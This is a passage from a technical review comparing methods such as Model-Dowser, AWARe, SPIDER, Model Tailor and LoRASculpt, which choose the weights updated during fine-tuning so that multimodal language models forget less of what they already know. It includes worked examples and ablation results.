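| Output sensitivity | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda score | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Model-Dowser score | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Output shift if the weight rises by 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

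Model-Dowser ranks the weights in exactly the reverse order of their size. With an update ratio of one quarter, only W₂₁ would be updated under the mask, even though it is the largest weight.

In this example, the scores rank the weights in the same order as the output shifts in the last row, but that agreement depends on the weights' values. If W₁₂ were 0.02 instead of 0.2, its score would fall to 0.4, the lowest of the four, and it would be trained. Raising it by 0.1 would still shift the output by 2.0, more than the same change to any other weight. The factor |Wᵢⱼ|, like the w² in the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, suits deletion better than fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues describe the substitution as a conservative surrogate for ranking weights, not a prediction of the exact shift. They did not test the score without it.

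They also extend the argument to many weights changing at once. To a first approximation, the total output shift is then at most the sum of the individual shifts. Because this is only an upper limit, freezing one weight can lower it and yet increase the actual shift, as with the two linked weights in the previous section.

### Estimating output sensitivity

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, takes one backward pass to find the derivatives of a single number with respect to everything inside the network. The output f has thousands of entries, so computing its full Jacobian this way would take thousands of backward passes for every prompt.

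Hwang and colleagues avoid this with Hutchinson's estimator. They draw a random vector ξ whose entries are all +1 or −1 and take its dot product with f. A single backward pass from this scalar gives ξ·Jᵢ for every neuron in the network. Squaring ξ·Jᵢ gives the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ, which is ‖Jᵢ‖², plus cross terms with random signs that average to zero over many draws.

For J₁ = (3, 4), the dot products with the four possible sign vectors are 7, −1, 1 and −7. Their squares average 25, the square of J₁'s true length.

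In practice Hwang and colleagues average the absolute values instead, because squaring a very small derivative can round it to zero in the 16-bit formats used for large models, which would erase the ranking among insensitive neurons. They prove that the average absolute value always lies between about 0.71 and 1 times the true length, and conclude that the ranking survives, but the proof does not quite guarantee that. In the example, the average absolute value is 4 for J₁ and 1 for J₂. The score of W₁₁ then falls from 3.0 to 2.4, below the 2.8 of W₂₂, and with an update ratio of one half the mask would train a different pair of weights. Such swaps should be less common in a real model, because when a neuron influences many output entries about equally, the average absolute value settles near 0.80 times the true length, so most scores shrink by a similar factor.

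### Prompts made from random tokens

The sensitivities and activations both depend on the input, and companies seldom release a model's training data. Model-Dowser therefore uses inputs that the model generates. Hwang and colleagues feed the model random tokens from its vocabulary and use the text it produces as a prompt. They make 64 prompts and draw 8 sign vectors for each, which takes about 512 backward passes.

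Each weight's importance score is the product of sensitivity, weight and activation, computed for each prompt and then averaged across prompts. A weight therefore scores highest when its input is active on the prompts for which its neuron matters.

Finally, the method ranks the weights within each layer, where "layer" means a single weight matrix. With an update ratio of 0.1, the lowest-scoring tenth of each matrix can change. Because this fraction is the same for every matrix, the method can't protect one layer more than another, even if the scores show that one is far more sensitive.

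### How well the scores hold up

To check the generated prompts, Hwang and colleagues computed a second set of scores from 64 real questions taken from the prior-ability tasks. The Spearman correlation between the two sets was 0.891, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They also made a mask from each set by marking the top 10% of weights. The Hamming distance between the masks, which is the fraction of weights they treat differently, was 0.050, compared with 0.226 for random selection.

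If both masks mark exactly 10% of the weights, a distance of 0.050 means that they share three quarters of their marked weights. But two unrelated masks of that size should have a distance of about 0.18, so each mask may have marked closer to 13% of the weights, with an overlap of about four fifths.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Both sets of scores contain the factor |Wᵢⱼ|, so they would agree to some extent even if the prompts carried no information. This shared factor may also explain why the correlation was already 0.861 with just 4 prompts and 2 sign vectors. Ranking the weights by size alone would have been a harder baseline to beat than random selection, which has a correlation of zero with anything. The Hamming test covers the top of the ranking, whereas a mask with an update ratio of 0.1 depends on where the lowest tenth ends.

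An ablation by Hwang and colleagues gives more direct evidence for the Jacobian factor, ‖Jᵢ‖. They fine-tuned the last 20 decoder layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO-Caption twice, once with the full score and once with a Wanda-style score that leaves out this factor.

| Update ratio | Score | Prior abilities | COCO-Caption | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Without Jacobian | 58.4 | 116.0 | 77.7 |
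| 0.1 | Full | 59.1 | 123.6 | 79.9 |
| 0.25 | Without Jacobian | 58.5 | 103.2 | 74.6 |
| 0.25 | Full | 58.9 | 108.2 | 76.3 |
| 0.5 | Without Jacobian | 58.1 | 100.7 | 73.7 |
| 0.5 | Full | 58.6 | 101.4 | 74.3 |

The full score did better in every comparison, but its advantage on prior abilities, which it is meant to protect, was at most 0.7 points. At the two smaller ratios, most of the gain was in caption quality.

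### What text-only probes can miss

Neither the generated prompts nor the real questions in the check contained images. Suppose an input to some matrix is 0.01 on ordinary text but 5 on the visual tokens of a photograph. Text-only probing would give every weight applied to this input a score 500 times too low. The mask would then probably select those weights for training, even though the model could need them to process images.

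Hwang and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the connector turns pictures into vectors of the same kind as word vectors and the decoder then processes both with the same weights. They cite *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026), which compared how strongly a decoder's loss responds to changes along text-like directions and along directions specific to images or sound. The ratio between the two was 0.94, so the decoder was about equally sensitive to both. But these were changes to the decoder's input, not to its weights. The result therefore has some bearing on the Jacobian factor in the score but none on the activation factor, which causes the error in the example above.

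In a more direct test in their appendix, they scored the weights with text alone and then with text plus an image of random pixels, matched to the average brightness and variation of ordinary photographs. The correlation between the scores was 0.882, and the Hamming distance between the masks was 0.081. They conclude that text-only probing is sufficient. But for masks that select exactly 10% of the weights, a distance of 0.081 means an overlap of only about 60%, so adding noise images changed the top group more than switching from generated prompts to real questions did. The test shows that adding visual tokens leaves most of the ranking intact, but because random pixels contain no objects, faces or writing, it can't show which weights respond to what is in a picture.

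Quantisation research offers some independent support for text-only statistics. Lin and colleagues calibrated their method on text and applied it to the language part of the multimodal model OpenFlamingo-9B. Plain rounding to 3 bits lowered the model's COCO caption score from 81.7 to 64.8, while their method lowered it only to 74.5. Activations measured on text therefore helped identify the channels that mattered for describing pictures.

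However, sensitivity differs between language and visual tokens. In *MBQ*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an image and caption through LLaVA-onevision-7B and found that gradients at the 13th decoder layer were on average more than ten times larger for language tokens than for visual ones. A small error in a visual token thus does much less harm, which is reassuring for a method that ignores visual tokens. But *MoMoVL* (2026), a paper on compressing multimodal models, reports that its model relied on visual tokens more in the shallow layers than in the deeper ones. Any mistakes from text-only probing may therefore be concentrated in the early decoder layers.

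When Hwang and colleagues also trained the image encoder, they computed its importance scores from random-pixel images because they could not use text. After caption training with an update ratio of 0.1, LLaVA averaged 59.3 on prior abilities, compared with 61.0 before training and 7.1 after full fine-tuning. They did not compare this with a random mask in the encoder, so the small update ratio, rather than the choice of parameters, may explain the result.

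### AWARe's score and mask

AWARe scores whole neurons and uses real images to do it. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, treat each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, which corresponds to one row of weights. They run a calibration set through the model once and score each neuron in three steps:

1. For each example, take the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared outputs over all tokens.
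2. Divide the result by the norm of these values across all the neurons in the matrix.
3. Average over the examples.

The division in step 2 keeps a few examples with large activations from dominating the ranking. Suppose two neurons have values of 30 and 40 on one example and 5 and 0 on another. A plain average ranks the second neuron higher, at 20 to 17.5. After normalisation, the values are 0.6 and 0.8 on the first example and 1 and 0 on the second, so the first neuron ranks higher, with an average of 0.8 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues credit this step for much of the method's success, but they did not test the method without it.

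Liao and colleagues then rank the neurons (rows) of all the target matrices together and freeze every weight in the top 30%. The targets are the query, key and value matrices of each decoder layer, plus the connector. All other decoder weights stay frozen, including the feed-forward blocks, because Zhu and colleagues had found that training attention causes less forgetting. Liao and colleagues calculate that about 17.5% of the parameters can change, leaving out the connector. For a decoder layer with vectors of length n, the seven matrices hold about 12n² weights, and 70% of the query, key and value weights comes to 2.1n². As a share of the target weights alone, AWARe's update ratio is 0.7.

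In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the frozen query and key neurons were concentrated in the early layers, while the frozen value neurons were spread more evenly. Ranking neurons across matrices allows such differences, but it also biases selection toward matrices with fewer outputs. Step 2 makes the squared values in each matrix add up to one, so if activity is spread evenly, each neuron scores 0.016 in a matrix with 4,096 outputs and 0.044 in one with 512. Many recent models have far fewer key and value outputs than query outputs, so a joint ranking would tend to freeze more of their key and value rows.

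### Does a large output mean an important neuron?

Liao and colleagues present AWARe as an application of the idea behind AWQ, but Lin and colleagues chose weights by the size of their inputs, whereas AWARe chooses them by the size of the output they produce. Deleting a neuron's whole row of weights would remove exactly that output. The formula for the effect of a small change to a weight does not include the output, only the input and how strongly the rest of the model responds. Attention partly justifies the score because it multiplies queries by keys, so a change to a key matters more when the matching query value is large.

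In the 2-by-2 layer, the outputs are 1.4 and 1.9, and AWARe's scores are 0.59 and 0.81. If half the weights may change, AWARe freezes the second row and trains the first. Model-Dowser freezes the first row instead, because the model's final output is five times as sensitive to the first neuron as to the second.

AWARe's scores did well in a direct comparison in which Liao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with different rules for choosing the frozen 30%. Prior abilities are measured by the average score on OKVQA, OCR-VQA, GQA and TextVQA, which was 61.1 before fine-tuning.

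| Rows frozen | Prior abilities after IconQA | IconQA | Prior abilities after COCO-Caption | COCO-Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.9 | 86.3 | 49.5 | 116.3 |
| Largest weights | 58.5 | 85.5 | 53.5 | 115.2 |
| Largest activations | 60.1 | 86.9 | 57.6 | 120.9 |

Freezing the most active rows preserved 8 to 10 points more than freezing random ones, without reducing performance on the new task. On IconQA, choosing which rows to freeze by weight size gave most of the same benefit and requires no calibration data.

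A very small number of rows may account for the effect. When Liao and colleagues froze only the top 1% of rows on IconQA, prior abilities averaged 58.4, compared with 49.9 when they froze a random 30%. This would fit Lin and colleagues' finding that 1% of channels matter far more than the rest. A run that trained the same matrices with no mask would make the comparison more secure, but the smallest fraction Liao and colleagues froze was 1%.

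### The choice of calibration set

Liao and colleagues normally calibrate AWARe on 200 training examples from each of the four tasks they later use to measure prior abilities. This gives AWARe an advantage on those tests that it would not have on tests of other abilities. To test calibration without these tasks, they substituted 600 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of illustrated questions from many academic subjects. They also tried calibrating on one of the four tasks at a time.

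The summary score for AWARe is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of prior-ability performance that remains, and the new-task score relative to full fine-tuning. It differs from the H-score used so far, and it can exceed 100 because AWARe often beats full fine-tuning on the new task. These are the results for IconQA.

| Calibration examples | Prior abilities kept | New task relative to full fine-tuning | Harmonic mean |
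|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA only | 95.1 | 108.5 | 101.4 |
| OCR-VQA only | 95.2 | 107.1 | 100.8 |
| GQA only | 96.3 | 107.6 | 101.6 |
| TextVQA only | 96.5 | 107.0 | 101.5 |
| MMMU | 97.4 | 106.3 | 101.7 |
| All four original tasks | 98.4 | 108.4 | 103.2 |

Calibrating on MMMU preserved prior abilities better than calibrating on any single original task, so variety seems to matter more than an exact match. On COCO-Caption, replacing the original tasks with MMMU lowered the summary score only from 108.0 to 107.9. Calibrating on a single task usually protected that task slightly better. For example, the TextVQA score was 1.1 points higher with TextVQA's own examples than with the next best single task.

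The choice of examples made little difference. Over three random draws of 200 examples per task, the summary score ranged from 102.8 to 103.2, and the table shows the highest. With 400 examples per task, it ranged from 102.5 to 102.7. The small differences between single tasks may therefore be noise, but the combined set's lead is probably real.

How AWARe counts tokens may matter more than which examples it uses. Its first step sums squared activations over every token, and an image often supplies many more tokens than the question. If an example had 500 visual tokens and 50 text tokens with activations of similar size, the image would contribute about 91% of the sum. *SalQ-VLM* (2025), a paper on quantisation, shows that visual tokens can dominate calibration in this way because there are so many of them. Li and colleagues raised the MMMU score of a 3-bit LLaVA-onevision-7B from 36.6% to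 40.2% by giving errors on visual tokens a tenth of the weight of errors on language tokens. Model-Dowser ignores visual tokens and AWARe may weight them too heavily, but neither paper tests a weighting in between.

### Single weights or whole rows

| | Model-Dowser | AWARe |
|---|---|---|
| What the mask freezes | Single weights | Whole rows |
| Candidates | All weights in the chosen decoder layers | Query, key, value and connector weights |
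| Ranking | Within each matrix | Across all target matrices |
| Usual update ratio | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Data | 64 prompts generated by the model | 800 examples from the original tasks, or 600 from MMMU |
| Scoring | Forward and backward passes | One forward pass per example |

A single-weight mask can treat important and unimportant weights in the same neuron differently, which a row mask can't do. However, training with a single-weight mask may change nearly every neuron a little. A neuron whose row is frozen still computes the same function of its inputs, although those inputs may change as earlier layers train.

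Model-Dowser computes its scores from the model alone, whereas AWARe also needs images and questions, and needs more of them as new tasks are added. In an experiment with five successive tasks, Liao and colleagues recomputed the scores before each new task, using MMMU and 100 stored examples from each earlier task. They describe AWARe as avoiding the memory buffers of replay methods, but this is true only of the training, since the scoring uses stored examples.

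Neither mask needs much memory. At one bit per weight, a mask for the 4.5 billion weights in the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B takes about 0.56 gigabytes, one sixteenth of what the weights themselves need in 16-bit format. A row mask is thousands of times smaller. Hwang and colleagues contrast their fixed mask with SPIDER, which keeps a history of gradients during training and needs about three times the memory of standard fine-tuning.

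Selecting whole rows also makes it easier to keep frozen weights unchanged. During training, AWARe splits each target matrix into an active part and a frozen part, then recombines them afterwards. AdamW skips the frozen part if it has no gradient. Model-Dowser's frozen weights are scattered through every matrix, so weight decay would still change them if only their gradients were masked.

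## Importance scores that use the new task

Unlike Model-Dowser and AWARe, some methods choose weights only after getting information from the new task. SPIDER chooses weights again at every training step. Model Tailor and Curvature-Guided Mixing undo some of the changes after training, while LoRASculpt prunes a LoRA adapter partway through training. Choosing later provides more information about the new task, but it can require more memory, and by the end of training the tuned weights may have moved too far from the original ones to combine well with them.

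### SPIDER: a new choice at every step

SPIDER, the method by Huang and colleagues that compares each weight's gradient with its original size, accumulates the gradients over many steps because a single batch of examples gives a noisy estimate. Gradients and sizes are in different units, so SPIDER converts both to a common scale:

1. Subtract the mean over all the weights and divide by the standard deviation.
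2. Apply the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

SPIDER compares two importance scores for each weight, I for prior abilities and G for the new task. It selects the weight for updating when G is greater than I.

This rule selects about half the weights. The sigmoid preserves order, so the test compares the two standardised values, which both average zero. If they are unrelated and have distributions of similar shape, G exceeds I about half the time. The exact share depends on the shapes. For example, if a few gradients are huge, most of the others fall below the mean, and the rule selects fewer than half the weights.

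SPIDER does not need a preset update ratio, which Huang and colleagues consider an advantage. But standardising also discards the overall size of the gradients, so SPIDER still selects about half the weights when the model has nearly mastered a task and all the gradients are small. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a task needs fewer updates, but they consider the extra loss of prior abilities acceptable.

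The mask is graded. For a selected weight, SPIDER computes G / (G + I), divides it by the average over all selected weights, and caps the result at 1. Every other weight gets 0. After each training step, it then sets

new weight = mask × trained weight + (1 − mask) × original weight

Here are three weights from a larger matrix, treating the first two as the only ones selected.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
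|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised size | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Standardised gradient | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| I | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| G | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| G / (G + I), if selected | 0.66 | 0.52 | – |
| Final mask value | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At each step, a mask value of 0.89 cuts the whole distance the weight has moved since training began by 11%, not just the latest change. If every step pushed weight 2 by the same amount, it would settle about eight steps' worth from its original value, whereas a typical run by Huang and colleagues has about 3,125 steps (10,000 examples, five passes, batches of 16). The graded mask therefore holds narrowly selected weights close to where they started, while weight 1 can move freely. In the algorithm as written, a weight that drops out of the selection for even one step returns to its original value.

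Grading seems to matter more than selection. On Flickr30k, replacing the plain mask with the graded one raised the score for prior abilities from 52.7 to 55.4 and the caption score from 73.4 to 83.5. Both gains are larger than those from replacing a random half with SPIDER's plain mask. Huang and colleagues did not apply the same pull to a random half of the weights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right weights.

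SPIDER needs extra memory because, for each trainable weight, it stores the original value for the reset, the accumulated gradient for the score, and a mask entry, which is a fraction and so does not fit in one bit. Huang and colleagues count the original weights and the gradients as the additions, while Hwang and colleagues count the gradient history and the mask. Both groups therefore count two numbers in addition to the weight itself, which gives the threefold memory figure. Hwang and colleagues could not use SPIDER on more than the last 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, even with 143-gigabyte processors.

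### Model Tailor: keeping a tenth of the changes

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tailor*, use post-training merging and keep the tuned values of at most 10% of the weights. To decide which to keep, the method combines two scores. One is simply the size of the change, |d|, where d is the tuned value minus the original. The other estimates how much the new task would suffer if the weight went back:

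sensitivity = d² / (2 × [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula with the change d in place of the weight, since the method returns weights to their old values instead of deleting them. The denominator contains the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian H. Zhu and colleagues work on one layer at a time and define the loss as the squared difference between the layer's outputs and those of the fully tuned layer on new-task examples. H then depends only on the layer's inputs, which makes it easy to compute.

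The method rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. It keeps the weights with the highest combined scores and then adjusts them to make up for the ones it has sent back. When weight m goes back, the best adjustment to the others is

adjustment = −dₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ × (column m of H⁻¹)

Suppose a neuron has two weights, each with a curvature of 2, and an off-diagonal Hessian entry of 1 because their inputs tend to rise and fall together. Training raised the first weight by 0.6 and the second by 0.2. Resetting only the second weight to its original value increases the new-task loss by ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.04. Both diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are 2/3 and the off-diagonal entries are −1/3, so the formula also raises the first weight by another 0.1, and the loss increases by only 0.03. This adjustment partly compensates for resetting the second weight, but it moves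 the first weight further from its original value.

Although the formula is designed only for the new task, the adjustment also improved performance on prior abilities. Zhu and colleagues tested it on InstructBLIP, a multimodal model in which they had trained only the connector on Flickr30k. The adjustment raised the new-task score from 93.2 to 94.4 and the average on prior abilities from 90.8 to 92.9. It is also the slow part of the method, because the time needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the layer's width.

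Neither score measures prior abilities. Zhu and colleagues start from an objective that limits how much the layer's outputs may change on old tasks. Because they assume the old data is unavailable, they instead limit the total distance from the original weights. The protection of prior abilities therefore depends on how many weights return to their original values, regardless of which ones.

Giving more weight to the size of the change helped the new task, while giving more to sensitivity helped prior abilities, even though the sensitivity score is computed only from new-task data. Perhaps ranking by size keeps the largest changes, which do the most damage to prior abilities, while ranking by sensitivity sometimes selects a smaller change to a weight with a more active input.

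Choosing weights after training makes it possible to combine models trained separately. Zhu and colleagues took 5% of the weights from a LLaVA model tuned on Flickr30k and 5% from one tuned on OKVQA and put both sets into the original model. The combined model scored 59.7 on Flickr30k and 30.2 on OKVQA, below the 75.4 and 38.1 of the separate models with 10% of the tuned weights. However, the separate models scored only 0.01 and 7.05 on each other's tasks.

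### Curvature-Guided Mixing: one objective for both tasks

Yang and colleagues also start from a finished fine-tuning run, but they put prior abilities into the objective. Take a single weight with original value w₀ and tuned value w₁. Let h₀ be the curvature of the old loss at w₀ and h₁ the curvature of the new loss at w₁. If each value is at a minimum of its own loss, the second-order approximation used earlier gives a combined cost for any value w, with α again setting how much prior abilities count:

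cost = ½ h₁ (w − w₁)² + ½ α h₀ (w − w₀)²

Now let λ be the share of the change to undo, so that w = w₁ − λd, where d = w₁ − w₀. Substituting this gives

cost = ½ d² × [ h₁ λ² + α h₀ (1 − λ)² ]

The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to λ is zero, which happens when h₁ λ = α h₀ (1 − λ). Therefore

λ = α h₀ / (h₁ + α h₀)

Yang and colleagues call this soft mixing. The size of the change cancels out, so how far to go back depends only on the two curvatures and α.

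Their hard version allows only λ = 0 (keep the tuned value) or λ = 1 (return to the original). Keeping the tuned value costs ½ α h₀ d², and going back costs ½ h₁ d². The score given earlier is the cost of going back minus the cost of keeping:

score = ½ (h₁ − α h₀) d²

A negative score means that restoring the weight's original value is better under the objective. The method restores a fixed share of the trained weights, starting with those that have the lowest scores.

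Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.50, with h₁ = 3, h₀ = 20 and α = 0.1. Then αh₀ = 2 and λ = 2/5, so soft mixing undoes 40% of the change and moves the weight back to 0.42.

| | Final value | New-task cost | Old-task cost, times α | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tuned value | 0.50 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Return to the original | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Soft mixing | 0.42 | 0.0096 | 0.0144 | 0.024 |

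The hard score is ½ × (3 − 2) × 0.2² = 0.02. It is positive, so the weight would normally keep its tuned value. With α = 1, λ would rise to 0.87 and the score would fall to −0.34, which would make the weight a strong candidate for returning to its original value. Yang and colleagues got their best results with α between about 0.1 and 0.15.

The hard version of Curvature-Guided Mixing usually worked best when it returned 10% of the trained weights to their pretrained values and kept the tuned values of the other 90%, an update ratio of 0.9. In Model Tailor, 10% is the share of trained weights that keep their tuned values, an update ratio of 0.1.

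The hard version had a higher H-score than soft mixing in all four experiments, for example 62.8 to 61.9 when LLaVA learned OKVQA, even though the method's own formula implies that soft mixing can never do worse. The formula must therefore leave out something that matters, such as interactions between weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that adjusting every weight a little is more disruptive than adjusting a few completely.

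In Curvature-Guided Mixing, the old-task half of the objective is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied that penalty throughout training, whereas Curvature-Guided Mixing applies it once at the end, using a quadratic approximation of the new task's loss. It estimates the curvature of both losses with the empirical Fisher. Collecting the Fisher for the new task during fine-tuning slowed training by about 8%. Yang and colleagues report even better results when they estimated the true Hessian diagonal with the random-sign method that Model-Dowser also uses.

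Parts of the score were removed in turn to see which ones matter. The table gives the resulting H-scores. The model used for LaTeX-OCR, the task of turning pictures of formulas into LaTeX code, was Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Score used to choose what goes back | LLaVA, OKVQA | LLaVA, Flickr30k | Qwen, LaTeX-OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes back | 53.9 | 53.6 | 66.5 |
| d² | 54.0 | 53.6 | 67.6 |
| h₁ d² | 53.1 | 53.6 | 67.2 |
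| −α h₀ d² | 61.7 | 55.8 | 71.7 |
| (h₁ − α h₀) d² | 62.8 | 56.2 | 72.7 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the old-task curvature, which supports including it. However, the d² and h₁d² rows are weak baselines. They reset the weights with the lowest scores, which mostly hardly moved, so resetting them barely changes the model. A better control would reset the weights that changed most, as the −α h₀ d² row would without the curvature. Yang and colleagues did not include this control, so some of the gain may come from undoing large changes rather than from using the curvature.

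Their masks at least have a recognisable structure. In an attention output matrix, the reverted weights formed vertical bands, so they tended to share inputs, whereas Model Tailor's mask for the same matrix looked like scattered noise. The bands fit Lin and colleagues' results for input channels.

### Random dropping, grafting and AdaDARE-γ

DARE (drop and rescale) undoes a random share p of the fine-tuning changes, without trying to find important weights, and multiplies the remaining changes by 1 / (1 − p). With p = 0.9, a tenth of the changes survive at ten times their size, so the average change stays the same. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) found that text models could lose 90% or even 99% of their changes this way and still perform the new task. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) attributes this to averaging. To a first approximation,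 the effect on the loss is a sum over very many weights, and random dropping with rescaling barely changes that sum.

The same reasoning applies to any dataset, including tests of prior abilities, so DARE should preserve the forgetting along with the learning. It did so in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. After caption training, LLaVA averaged 57.3 on prior abilities without DARE and 56.9 with it, compared with 61.0 before training. The diagonal forgetting formula instead predicts ten times the damage, because DARE keeps a tenth of the changes and multiplies their squared size by a hundred. DARE hardly changed the scores, which suggests that much of the forgetting came from many small changes acting together, an effect the diagonal formula ignores.

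Grafting learns its mask from the new task. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) start with the weights that changed most, then use gradient steps to adjust the selection until the new-task loss is low. In RoBERTa-base, a small text model, keeping the tuned values of only 0.01% of the weights recovered at least 95% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. This worked after training with plain gradient steps, but after training with AdamW they found no such small set unless they had also penalised the total size of the changes.

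*AdaDARE-γ*, by Xie, Yang and colleagues, is a less random version of DARE. It keeps each change with a probability proportional to |d| × √h, up to a limit of 1, so a change is more likely to survive when it is large or when the new-task curvature is high. It then multiplies the surviving changes by a factor γ, usually 0.5. This halves the average change, which by the quadratic formula should cut forgetting to about a quarter whichever weights survive. Plain DARE has no such factor, so some of AdaDARE-γ's advantage in preserving prior abilities may come from scaling alone. With γ set to 1, the selection still improved on DARE at the new task, especially when few changes survived.

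### Pruning inside an adapter

LoRA can change every weight in a matrix because each entry of BA, the product of its two small matrices, is a sum:

(BA)ᵢⱼ = Bᵢ₁A₁ⱼ + Bᵢ₂A₂ⱼ + … + BᵢᵣAᵣⱼ

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. Every entry of BA is non-zero unless its terms cancel or vanish. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, but merging it changes all 16.8 million weights.

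A mask on BA itself is no help during training, because the masked product generally can't be split back into two small matrices. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASculpt*, prune A and B separately instead. With rank 1, if B holds (1, 2) and A holds (3, 4), all four entries of the product are non-zero. Setting the second entry of each to zero leaves only one of the four. At higher ranks, the product adds together r of these patterns, which gradually fill in each other's gaps. If the non-zero entries fall at random and make up a share s of each small matrix, the expected update ratio for the merged matrix is

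1 − (1 − s²)ʳ

Liang and colleagues keep 10% of each small matrix. The formula then gives an update ratio of 14.9% at rank 16, 27.5% at rank 32 and 47% at rank 64, so the same pruning protects far fewer of the original weights at rank 64. In nearly every layer they measured at ranks 16 and 32, the actual ratio was lower than the formula's figure. These measurements are more reassuring than the paper's probability bound. For a rank-16 adapter on a square matrix of width 4,096, the bound allows up to a 15% chance that the actual ratio differs from the expected one by ten percentage points or more.

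After a warm-up period, LoRASculpt chooses which adapter entries to keep, and the choice stays fixed. It keeps the largest entries, on the grounds that an entry's size reflects the updates it has accumulated. This reasoning suits B better than A, because LoRA normally starts B at zero and A at random values.

The method also adds a term to the training loss that penalizes changes to large original weights, which steers the adapter towards changing small ones. Liang and colleagues tested both parts by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on IconQA with rank-32 adapters.

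| | Prior abilities | IconQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 44.8 | 82.5 |
| With pruning | 54.7 | 84.5 |
| With pruning and the penalty | 56.1 | 85.3 |

Pruning accounts for most of the gain. Like SPIDER, the method measures the original weights' importance only by their size, and this part adds relatively little.

Some of the forgetting in a LoRA run may come from parameters outside the adapter. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary LoRA at rank 64 scored only 5.1 on prior abilities and 37.2 on IconQA when the connector was trained in full. Freezing the connector raised those scores to 50.8 and 84.6. LoRASculpt reached 55.3 and 84.7 with the connector still fully trained, and 59.6 and 85.3 with a similarly penalised adapter on the connector too.

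### Which methods need examples of old tasks

| Method | When it chooses | What it uses from the new task | Old-task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | At every step | Accumulated gradients | None |
| LoRASculpt | Once, after a warm-up | Sizes of adapter entries | None |
| Model Tailor | After training | Changes and layer inputs | None |
| DARE | After training | Changes | None |
| Grafting | After training | Changes and the new-task loss | None |
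| AdaDARE-γ | After training | Changes and curvature | VQAv2 validation questions, to set γ |
| Curvature-Guided Mixing | After training | Changes and squared gradients | 8 per task |

Curvature-Guided Mixing needs only eight examples per task, and these may be why it can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. But the examples come from the kinds of task later used to test prior abilities, which gives the method the same advantage on those tests that AWARe has. Xie and colleagues set γ partly on VQAv2, which is also one of their tests of prior abilities.

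Methods that need no old examples can still use old-task information indirectly. In Model Tailor, the balance between the two scores and the number of weights kept both affect prior abilities. Anyone who chooses these settings by checking prior-ability benchmarks is using information from the old tasks.

### Does repair after training come too late?

Methods that work after training keep all the original weights, so they can always restore the original model exactly. But critics doubt that, after unrestricted training, any mixture of old and new weights will perform well on both the original tasks and the new one.

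Huang and colleagues argue that training adjusts all the weights together to suit the new task, so replacing some of them afterwards works against that training. Liang and colleagues add that pruning an adapter after training tends to reduce performance on the new task as more of the adapter is removed. Hwang and colleagues call merging "inherently reactive" and found that Model Tailor, DARE and grafting broke down once training reached the early decoder layers.

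Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective rather than the timing. They argue that Model Tailor forgets too much because it minimises only the new task's loss, and that SPIDER, although it acts during training, uses a scoring rule without a firm theoretical basis. A method that considers both losses should find a good mixture if one exists. Their results support this for the upper layers. With LLaVA fine-tuned on OKVQA, the hard version scored 65.7 on prior abilities, compared with 66.1 before training, and 60.2 on OKVQA, compared with 58.0 for the fully tuned model.

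But Yang and colleagues trained only the last 12 of LLaVA's 32 layers and the last 6 of Qwen's, and the older merging methods were also stable at a depth of 12 layers in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. The joint objective assumes that the mixed weights stay close enough to both the original and the tuned values for both quadratic approximations to hold. Deeper or longer training makes that assumption less likely to hold. Yang and colleagues did not test it under those conditions or compare their method with SPIDER.

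Other evidence suggests that unrestricted training is not always a handicap. Panigrahi and colleagues took the small sets of weights that grafting had found in RoBERTa-base and trained only those, starting again from the original model. Both approaches changed the same weights, but grafting applied the restriction after training instead of during it. Restricting the weights from the start worked better on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for grafting and 88.0% for full fine-tuning. But on data unlike the training examples, the grafted models often did much better than fully fine-tuned ones, and training only the same small set of weights from the start did not bring the same benefit.

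## Restricting updates by layer and component

A coarser approach than scoring weights or neurons is to train only certain whole matrices or layers, chosen by their role in the model. This requires no calibration set or stored mask. AWARe keeps the feed-forward blocks frozen because of experiments in which Zhu and colleagues directly compared the parts of a model.

### Five skills in sequence

LLaVA-OneVision-7B learned five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in scenes and telling the time from clock faces. Training made one pass through about 108,000 examples, without mixing in data from earlier stages. Eight other benchmarks, including tests on charts, documents, diagrams and science questions, measured the model's prior abilities. Its average score on them was 76.4 before training. The output embeddings,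 the matrix that turns the decoder's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, stayed frozen.

The table averages three different orders of the five skills. All figures are changes in percentage points from the original model.

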